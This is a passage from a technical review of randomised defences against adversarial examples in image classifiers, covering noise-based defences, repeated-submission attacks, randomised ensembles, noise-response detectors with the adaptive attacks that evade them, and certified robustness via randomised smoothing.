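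Even that improvement depends on the formulas using the same noise draw before and after the attack. With a fresh draw for the attacked input, the last column would be 0.75 for the original classifier and 0.72 for the retrained one, both below the undefended 0.82.

Noise does raise the share of all inputs classified correctly when $\varepsilon$ is above 1, where the attack can move even an average input across the boundary. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, the retrained classifier gets 0.36 with noise and 0.31 without, but a classifier that always answered $+1$ would get 0.50.

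### Before and after training on the noise

Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks, using Imagenette and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. They attacked each defended network before and after fine-tuning it on images that the defence had processed, and took a vote over 500 predictions per image.

One defence was a reduced version of the Barrage of Random Transforms, with up to six transformations. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The other defence was Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.5. At $\sigma=0.3$ and above, targeted attacks almost never worked on the original network but worked far more often after fine-tuning. Attacks on both defences became more successful as fine-tuning went on.

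These success rates leave out images that already met the attacker's goal, so images that the noise alone caused the network to misclassify don't count as successes for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack also counts as a failure when the vote returns a third label, which may often happen with a network that has never seen strong noise. The results before fine-tuning therefore overstate how much protection there was to lose. The results after fine-tuning are more informative, at least for the Barrage, because a defender would want to use the fine-tuned network, which was accurate but had almost no robustness.

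Gao and colleagues conclude that these defences work by introducing errors and don't make the task itself more robust. They see more promise in randomness that switches between independent ways of solving a problem. For example, a system that listens for a spoken keyword could use a different band of frequencies each time. If each band alone is enough to recognise the word, the attacker has to spread a limited distortion over all of them.

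### Submitting the same image again

Suppose a random classifier labels an image correctly 99% of the time. Its chance of being right in all of 100 independent tries is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Lucas and colleagues call this effect of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between tries and needs to see only the final label.

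A classifier with a fixed random seed uses the same noise every time, so asking again doesn't help. If $p(x)$ is the random classifier's chance of labelling image $x$ correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(x)^N\right]\le\mathbb{E}_x\left[p(x)\right].$$

The left side is the expected share of images that the random classifier gets right $N$ times in a row. The right side is the expected accuracy with one draw fixed in advance. The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single image, because a fixed draw may give the wrong label every time.

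How much the random classifier loses depends on how many images have a $p(x)$ strictly between 0 and 1. Voting pushes $p(x)$ towards 0 or 1 for most images. With two classes, if 60% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, a vote of 100 copies is right about 97% of the time, so the image has only a 6% chance of being classified correctly on all 100 tries. With a vote of 1,000 copies, the persistent attacker gains only on images whose copies split nearly evenly.

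Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise added. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes. The random version did worse than the fixed version at every vote size, including the usual 100 copies. No attacker had altered the images, so all the extra errors came from the defence's noise. An attacker who also perturbed the image would start from a lower $p(x)$.

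### The same defences with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues then ran ordinary PGD attacks on random and fixed versions of three CIFAR-10 defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five copies. The second defence adds noise and then nudges the image to raise its plausibility score from an energy-based model. Its random and fixed versions were almost equally robust at all four distortion limits.

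The third was DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Robust accuracy was 88% for the fully random version, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% with two patterns used in turn. With three patterns, it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

Replacing randomness with a fixed vote has some theoretical support. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough seeds, all drawn in advance, has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the random classifier. The number of seeds must grow with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values has 17 options if pixels stay whole numbers, so the logarithm is about 8,700. Five copies were enough in practice against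 PGD, but the theorem covers every possible perturbation.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the noise voids randomised smoothing's proof of robustness if the attacker knows which noise the defender will use, because the proof depends on the noisy copies being a fresh random sample. They see easier testing as the main benefit. With a deterministic classifier, researchers can search a small slice of the space around an image point by point and check whether gradient attacks find the same errors.

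They ran the grid search in slices of one to six dimensions on a deterministic defence that keeps only each layer's largest activations. It found 95% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, whereas a single PGD run found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92%. The defence had made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but had not removed them.

### When knowing the draw helps the attacker

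Let $s_\theta(\delta)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ fools the classifier under noise draw $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who doesn't know the draw has to choose one perturbation for all of them. An attacker who knows it can choose a different perturbation each time, so

$$\max_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[s_\theta(\delta)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_\delta\,s_\theta(\delta)\right].$$

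Keeping the draw secret therefore never hurts the defender against a single attempt. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) calls the difference between the two sides the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. The gap is zero if one perturbation works against every draw that the attacker could defeat separately.

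Fixing the noise probably made so little difference to randomised smoothing because its network had trained on noisy images and its vote averages over copies, so the best perturbation should vary little from draw to draw. Diffusion models are much more sensitive to the draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured the direction in which a diffusion model moved an image. The average correlation between directions was only 0.22 with different noise on the same image, but 0.93 with the same noise on slightly different images. The internal noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

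In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker gains from knowing this noise. One of their defences, which uses noise only when corrupting the image, lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Another, which also adds noise while cleaning the image, kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise from both stages. Liu and Wei cite a robust accuracy of 16.8% when the attacker knows every draw, compared with about 46% under attacks that average over draws.

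These results cast doubt on Lucas and colleagues' reading of DiffPure. Their 88% for the random version is far above 46%, which suggests that their attack was weak. They also describe the initial corruption as DiffPure's only random part, although the denoising can add noise too. If that noise stayed random in their test, their "fixed" noise version was still partly random, and its 67% is too high.

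Liu and Wei treat robustness under fixed noise as genuine and the rest as gradient masking. That may be too harsh, because an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the noise draw can't tailor the perturbation to it. But an attack that averages over draws may miss the best shared perturbation. Accuracy against an ideal single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 16.8%, or slightly lower, to about 46%.

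### Random against deterministic classifiers

A fixed seed is only one deterministic alternative, and theorists have asked whether randomness can beat all of them. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game with two classes in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker responds. They proved that for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, some random mixture does better. It uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise uses $h_2$, the best reply to the optimal attack on $h_1$. In a small worked example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against an even mixture.

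The proof assumes a penalty for attacking. In one version, the attacker loses $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input altered, and $\alpha$ must be greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ then gains $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to make it.

Without such a penalty, the conclusion reverses for two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that every random two-class classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Suppose the random classifier answers "1" with probability $h(x)$. Picking a threshold between 0 and 1 at random, and answering "1" when $h(x)$ exceeds it, gives the same probabilities, so the random classifier is a mixture of threshold classifiers. For ordinary noise, the perturbation that pushes $h(x)$ furthest the wrong way is the best attack on all of them. Hiding the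 threshold therefore doesn't help, and the best single threshold does at least as well as the average. In Gao and colleagues' model, a threshold of one half gives the full vote, which scores 0.69 under attack, compared with 0.64 for a single random draw.

Mixtures can still help a defender who has only a limited set of classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe infinitely many linear classifiers that an attacker can fool one at a time but never two at once. Each has a robust accuracy of zero on the example's single input, while a random choice among them has 100%. Each classifier's boundary lies exactly at the distortion limit from that input. A single linear classifier with a more distant boundary would do equally well, but the set doesn't include one.

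With more than two classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one even when the attacker faces no penalty. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five equally likely inputs in a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point. A deterministic classifier must choose one label there, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs, for a robust accuracy of 40%. A random classifier can choose each of the two labels half the time at every such point, so it protects every input half the time, for a robust accuracy of 50%. Other constructed examples have gains approaching 50 percentage points.

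These gains require inputs from different classes to lie within twice the distortion limit of each other and to form particular arrangements, such as the ring. If the classes are further apart, a perfect deterministic classifier already makes no errors under attack. The examples prove that randomness can be necessary, but they don't show that photographs are arranged this way.

### A mixture that averaging failed to break

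Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first, then used the second for 20% of predictions. Under PGD on the average loss, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. With only two networks, the attack could compute the average exactly, without sampling.

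Even when an attack computes the average over the networks exactly, that average can be the wrong objective. Suppose one small perturbation fools the first network and a different one fools the second. Either would succeed half the time against a mixture that picks each network with equal probability, but a compromise between them may fool neither. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that averaged PGD can miss such perturbations even with linear classifiers. The paper's attack takes the networks one at a time, looks for a perturbation that fools the current one, and keeps it if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

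They rebuilt the mixture with a smaller network, at a limit of 8/255. Averaged PGD left its accuracy at 61.1%, above the 45.7% of the adversarially trained network alone. The new attack cut it to 40.7%. Ten random restarts had not helped averaged PGD. The mixture did best under the new attack when it always used the first network, which made it deterministic.

A simple calculation would have shown that the 61.1% figure was too high. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), only the first network in such a mixture has any robustness. The defender used that network for about 90% of predictions, so the attacker can succeed at least 90% of the time on the 54.3% of images where it is vulnerable. On the rest, the attacker can succeed at least 10% of the time by attacking the second network. The mixture's robust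 accuracy therefore can't exceed 46.5%.

The same weakness could affect DRIFT, whose training makes its four filters' gradients conflict. In a similar case, Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked an ensemble that randomly picks one of three networks, which resisted each other's adversarial examples. Their attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%, compared with 43.4% under averaged PGD.

### One attempt or many

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure expected accuracy against one perturbation, chosen by an attacker who knows everything except the random draw. Lucas and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of many tries works. Their measure suits attackers who can fail with little effort or risk, such as someone uploading banned images from disposable accounts. The one-attempt measure suits a system that locks an account after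 a failure, or the real-time attacks that Sharad and colleagues had in mind.

The fixed version isn't always better against repeated attempts, however. Lucas and colleagues let the attacker resubmit only the same image, but a real attacker could change the image between tries and learn from each label. Fixed noise makes those labels consistent, so they are easier to learn from, and Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against such attacks.

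A defender might try to get both benefits by computing the noise from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting an image always gives the same answer. But changing one pixel by a single step would produce new noise, so the attacker could keep trying until a draw failed. Voting over enough noise draws to make nearly every answer stable would stop this more reliably, but it would also remove most of the unpredictability that randomness was meant to provide.

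## Using the response to noise to detect adversarial examples

Some defenders reject any input whose outputs shift unusually under noise, instead of relying on the label of a noisy copy. Two detectors from 2019 worked well against standard attacks, and one caught 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. Both failed against attackers who made examples that respond to noise as clean images do. Detectors from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the response to noise, and their designers have mostly tested them against attackers who don't know about the detector.

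### How noise shifts the log-odds

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how noise changes the gap between two logits, which they call the log-odds of the two classes. For an input with predicted label $\hat y$ and any other class $z$, the average change is

$$g_z(x)=\mathbb E_\eta\left[f(x+\eta)_z-f(x+\eta)_{\hat y}\right]-\left[f(x)_z-f(x)_{\hat y}\right].$$

A large positive $g_z$ means that noise moves the network towards class $z$. Networks confuse some pairs of classes more easily than others, so Roth and colleagues rescaled $g_z$ using its mean and standard deviation on clean images. They also gave each pair of classes its own threshold, choosing the one that caught the most adversarial examples while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. The detector rejects an input if the rescaled $g_z$ exceeds its threshold for any class $z$, and the class that exceeds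 it by the most is the best guess at the true label.

If the logits were linear in the input, the noise would average out and $g_z$ would be zero everywhere, even next to the boundary. For a smooth network and weak Gaussian noise, $g_z$ is roughly $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the log-odds' second derivatives over all pixel values. The test therefore measures curvature rather than distance to the boundary. This is consistent with another measurement by Roth and colleagues, who found that the nearest boundary was slightly further from adversarial examples (0.37 in L2) than from clean images (0.27). Under noise, the true class gained probability faster than any other class but generally didn't overtake the wrong one, so the label predicted under noise would not have been enough to correct the error.

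The test caught 99.1% of adversarial examples for the best CIFAR-10 network when PGD was limited to 8/255 in L-infinity, and it flagged 0.2% of clean images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% for all five networks. A small additional classifier, trained on the rescaled statistics, corrected labels and raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, and the defence flagged 4.5% of clean images.

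### Too stable to be natural

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained why averaging was not enough. They split the statistic into two parts:

$$g_z(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\eta\left[f(x+\eta)_z-f(x+\eta)_{\hat y}\right]}_{\text{large if noise tends to change the label}}+\underbrace{f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x)_z}_{\text{large if the network is very confident}}.$$

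Minimal adversarial examples have a large first part because they lie close to the boundary, while PGD examples have a large second part because PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong label. An attack that averages over noise reduces the first part but leaves the second abnormally large. The resulting example is very stable, but the network is more confident about it than about a clean image.

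Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, aimed for ordinary stability instead. For each class $t$, they recorded the average logits of clean images, $h_t$, and of noisy copies of those images, $h'_t$. Their "logit mimicry" attack then minimised

$$0.25\,\lVert f(x')-h_t\rVert_2+0.75\,\lVert f(x'+\eta)-h'_t\rVert_2.$$

They compared it with two attacks that use Carlini and Wagner's margin loss and require a large lead for the target class. All three used 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that Roth and colleagues' test caught when it flagged 5% of clean images. Noise levels are converted to the 0–1 pixel scale.

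| Noise level of the test | Margin loss | Margin loss, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The test flagged mimicry examples less often than clean images. The bottom row also supports Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. At a noise level of 5, about 92% of pixel values become fully black or fully white, so the noisy logits can hardly depend on the image. The test then mostly measures confidence before the noise is added, which averaging does not lower.

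At a noise level of 0.05, a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of clean images cut detection of the averaged attack from 48.8% to 3.6%, so in that one setting, optimising for stability was nearly enough to evade detection.

Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the test with a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise as input. After training on mimicry examples, this detector caught 62.7% of them. When they added the detector's loss to the attack, the rate fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining against new attacks, the detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those made to evade it. They conclude that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is broad for a study of one classifier and one small detector, although the repeated retraining gave the defender a fair chance.

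Tramèr and colleagues independently found a very similar attack. Instead of a class average, they copied the logits of a single clean image $x_t$ from another class, by minimising $\lVert f(x')-f(x_t)\rVert_2^2$ within the same limit of 8/255. Even with no noise in the objective, the test caught only 17% of these examples. A version of the test with ten noise sources caught only 10%, because each source needs a looser threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same. When they averaged the same objective over noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detection rate was 0%. (Gao and colleagues' later attack did nearly as well with one noise draw per step.)

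### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, added a condition intended to catch examples that are too deep in the wrong class. Clean images usually keep their label under random noise, yet a few gradient steps are enough to change it. The detector therefore makes three measurements:

- the total change in the class probabilities $p$ after adding Gaussian noise, $\Delta=\lVert p(x)-p(x+\eta)\rVert_1$
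- the number of gradient steps needed to reach a chosen class, $K_t$
- the number of gradient steps needed to reach any other class, $K_u$

Yu and colleagues' detector rejects an input if any of the three values exceeds its threshold. They set the thresholds so that the detector flags either 10% or 20% of clean images. The noise level was 0.1 on ImageNet but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where their network tolerated much less noise. The detector by He and colleagues also used distances to the boundary, but measured them in random directions.

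An attacker can reduce $\Delta$ by moving deeper into the wrong class, but this increases the number of steps needed to get back out. When Yu and colleagues attacked the noise condition alone on ImageNet, $\Delta$ reached the normal range after about 100 steps, and $K_t$ began to leave its normal range at almost the same point.

For their strongest test, they combined four terms into one loss:

$$\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4.$$

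$L_1$ makes the network give the wrong label. Its target is the clean image's probabilities with those of the true and target classes swapped, which avoids excessive confidence. $L_2$ is the average of $\Delta$. $L_3$ favours examples that a single gradient step can move into a randomly chosen class, and $L_4$ favours those that a single step can move out of the target class. The L-infinity limit was 0.1, about 25 on the 0–255 scale, and the distortion was often visible.

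The table shows detection rates on ImageNet with the PGD version of this attack, when each test flagged 20% of clean images.

| Attack's learning rate | Noise condition alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Attacks that got past one condition tended to fail the other, which made the detector seem hard to evade. The full detector's lowest detection rate was 49% on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10, while earlier detectors caught almost no similar attacks. But when the detector flagged only 10% of clean images, its lowest rates were 26% and 19%. Checking a clean image also took about five seconds.

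The conflict between the conditions is smaller than these results suggest. At a noise level of 0.1, 99% survival on a flat boundary requires an L2 margin of only 0.23. If an attacker or defender moves every value of a 224 × 224 image by 0.005 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the gradient is spread over the pixels like random noise, the image moves about 1.5 towards the boundary, more than six times the margin. An example can therefore be stable under noise and still be one step from the boundary, as clean images are. The real margin would be larger because the noise condition depends on probabilities rather than labels, but the step is long enough to allow for that. $L_2$ also pushes $\Delta$ towards zero, although the attacker only needs to bring it below the threshold. This moves the example further past the boundary than necessary and makes the other condition harder to meet.

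### A search along a straight line

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four terms at once, especially since only one of them had an adjustable weight. They also found that Yu and colleagues' version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign, both in the attack and in the detector's step count. The raw gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be as small as $10^{-5}$ when the network is confident, and close to 1 when it is unsure. The number of steps therefore depended on the network's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign.

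Their own attack didn't use a combined loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, then searched the line between it and the clean image,

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x.$$

If a point on the line was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, they moved towards the clean image. If it was close to the boundary but unstable, they moved towards $x'$. Each move halved the remaining interval, and if a point failed both conditions they started again with a new $x'$. (The printed rule for updating $\alpha$ appears to have the two directions swapped, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

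This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The attack stayed within the original paper's threat model, whose main distortion limit was 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues give no separate result for a limit of 0.03. Yu and colleagues' detector had done better at that limit against their own attack, catching at least 57% of adversarial examples when it flagged 20% of clean images.

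### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, applied the same idea to CLIP, a network that classifies an image by finding the text description that best matches it. They measured how far noise moves CLIP's internal representation of an image, as a share of the representation's length. Noise of up to 4/255 moved the representations of adversarial images less than those of clean ones. Their defence therefore treats an image as suspicious if its representation moves by less than 0.2, and tries to undo the attack by pushing the representation away from its current position. An attack optimised for maximum stability under noise would be easier for this defence to detect.

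Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that the pattern reverses under stronger noise, which moves adversarial images much further than clean ones. They used uniform noise of 24/255 to decide when to apply Xing and colleagues' correction. Accuracy on clean images rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and accuracy on attacked images stayed near 70%. *FPT-Noise* (2025) uses the difference between an image's responses to noise of 4/255 and 32/255. An attacker could in principle copy a clean image's response at both levels by adding a term to the mimicry loss for each level.

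Malik and colleagues didn't include such an attacker in their main tests. They made the adversarial examples on undefended CLIP, assuming that attackers use the public model and don't know about the defence. They say the defences they built on, including Xing and colleagues', used the same protocol. They also tried EOT, which lowered the average of clean and attacked accuracy only from 71.4% to 70.4%, but EOT alone doesn't optimise for a normal response to noise. The difference between clean and adversarial images largely disappeared in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so this kind of detector probably can't add much to adversarial training.

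Some new detectors are tested against attackers who know about them. *GraphRectify* (2026), which uses a network's internal activity rather than noise, includes attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) returns to the simplest form of the test and applies it to medical scans. The classifiers output only the probability that the patient is ill. The detector adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.03$ eight times and takes the median change in that probability. Its standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean scans. Across three networks, three kinds of scan and four attacks, it caught 94.8% of adversarial examples and flagged 3.0% of clean scans.

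The paper lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, but doesn't report any attempt at one. Its attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so the examples stayed close to the boundary. An attacker could continue past that point. Suppose that noise lowers the logit for the wrong answer by 3. If the logit starts at 0.5, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.08, which the detector would almost certainly flag. If it starts at 6, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. The detector doesn't check for excessive confidence, so an example made as stable as possible would probably defeat it.

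## Randomised smoothing: what a vote over Gaussian noise can guarantee

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness to small perturbations, whereas a defence that has merely survived past attacks may still fail against the next one. A network trained on noisy images classifies many copies of an input, each with different Gaussian noise added. The share of copies given the most common label determines a certified radius, an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change which label is most common. On ImageNet, the best recent classifiers correctly label about half of the test images with a certified radius of at least 1.0. A perturbation of length 1.0 has a root mean square of only 0.66 on the 0–255 scale.

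### How agreement between noisy copies gives a radius

Cao and Gong had no proof that their vote was robust. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first such proof for a defence of this kind. Its network contains a layer that adds noise, and the defender runs the network repeatedly with fresh noise and averages each label's score. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can change a noisy statistic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then established the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

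Their base network trains on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the vote uses the same noise level. The proof holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network has never seen such noisy images and may not label them consistently. Suppose that the most common label, A, wins at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and that no other label wins more than $p_B$. The vote then returns A for every input within an L2 distance

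$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A copy at $x+z$ becomes more or less likely by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot z}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ extends in the direction of $\delta$. The worst base classifier for the defender gives label A to the copies that lose the most likelihood, which are those furthest back along $\delta$. They fill a half-space, so the boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the move, label A still wins a share

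$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and any other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least as much. By the same argument, a rival label's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. The two shares meet when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=R$.

For example, let $\sigma=0.5$, with $p_A$ at least 0.99 and $p_B$ at most 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.326$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.326+2.326)=1.16$. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of this length is a root-mean-square change of 5.3 on the 0–255 scale. A typical draw of the noise is 24 times as long. If the perturbation is half as long as the radius, at least 88% of the noisy copies still get label A. At the full radius, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

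### What no attack can do

Within $R$, no attack can change the vote over an unlimited number of copies. This includes OptMargin, averaged gradients and any future method, because the proof allows for the worst perturbation against the worst base classifier. Beyond $R$ there is no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved that any longer perturbation would change the vote for some base classifier with the same vote shares. A particular network may withstand larger perturbations, but we can't tell from the vote shares.

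If the boundary is flat, voting changes no labels and $R$ is exactly the distance to the boundary. In that case, smoothing proves how robust the network already is but doesn't make it more robust. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a wrong label can also be certified.

The certificate does not cover the label given to a single noisy copy. In the example above, a perturbation of length 1.0 is inside the certified radius but could leave only 63% of copies with the right label. The vote would still be right, but a defence that classifies one copy, as DIGN does, could be wrong 37% of the time.

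### Estimating the vote from a sample

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh set of 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is too high with probability at most $\alpha=0.001$.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label with radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

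The fresh set matters because choosing the winner and measuring its share on the same copies would bias the estimate upwards. The procedure has barely changed since, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it with the same $\alpha$ and 10,000 copies in the second step.

The number of copies limits the radius, as this calculation for $\sigma=0.5$ shows.

| Noisy copies | Certified radius if 99% agree | Certified radius if all agree |
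|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |

If all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is still only $3.8\sigma$. (Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists a radius of 2.0 for $\sigma=0.5$ on ImageNet, which exceeds this limit, so the result presumably belongs to $\sigma=1$.) The limit also explains how OptMargin could beat Cao and Gong's vote so easily on CIFAR-10. Their noise was uniform, but Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 0.0115, could certify a radius of at most 0.044, and OptMargin's examples were about 0.25 from the originals.

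Step 4 assumes that all the copies without label A could share one rival label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that bounding the runner-up's share separately can certify a label that wins less than half the vote. With $p_A=0.45$ and $p_B=0.2$, the full formula gives a radius of $0.36\sigma$, while the simpler version abstains.

When all copies agree, reducing $\alpha$, the allowed chance of a false certificate, from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. This is a smaller increase than Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) suggest in *LipNeXt*, where they object that even a 0.1% chance is too much for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more copies. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

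A defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine returns the most common label if it beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the real classifier abstain by moving an image almost as far as $R$, where the vote may be nearly tied, although this can't make the ideal vote wrong.

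### Attacking the average output

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack on the vote itself. Let $p(x)_y$ be the probability that the base network gives the true label $y$. Their attack maximises

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[p(x+\delta+\eta)_y\right],$$

whereas Expectation over Transformation with cross-entropy loss maximises $\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[-\log p(x+\delta+\eta)_y\right]$. The only difference is whether the logarithm comes before or after the averaging, but it changes which perturbation looks best. Take a two-class problem with two noisy copies. One perturbation lowers the true label's probability to 0.9 on one copy and 0.0001 on the other, and another lowers it to 0.3 on both. The average loss is 4.66 for the first pair and 1.20 for the second, so an attacker using it would choose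 the perturbation that fools just one copy. The average probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30, so Salman and colleagues' objective favours the one that fools both.

Cohen and colleagues had found the average loss ineffective against their classifiers. With one noise draw per step, the new attack did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network, and it kept improving up to about 128 draws. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that averaging helps when the noise is strong.

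Salman and colleagues then applied the attack to each training image, added Gaussian noise to the result, and trained the base network on the noisy copies. To save time, they used between one and eight noise draws and kept them fixed throughout each attack, much as OptMargin does with its offsets. Adversarial training offers no proof by itself, but Cohen and colleagues' certification still works on the resulting network.

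Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the vote labels correctly with a guarantee out to at least the stated radius. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5. The new networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was even higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under attack. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less, because it doesn't prepare the network for the noisy copies used in the vote. Pre-training on ImageNet and using extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 to 63%.

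### Denoisers and certified accuracy since 2019

Training a large network on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and a defender may already have a good classifier for clean ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise. The defender chooses the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and removes the noise in one step. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), taking many steps is slower and lets errors build up until the cleaned image differs substantially from the original.

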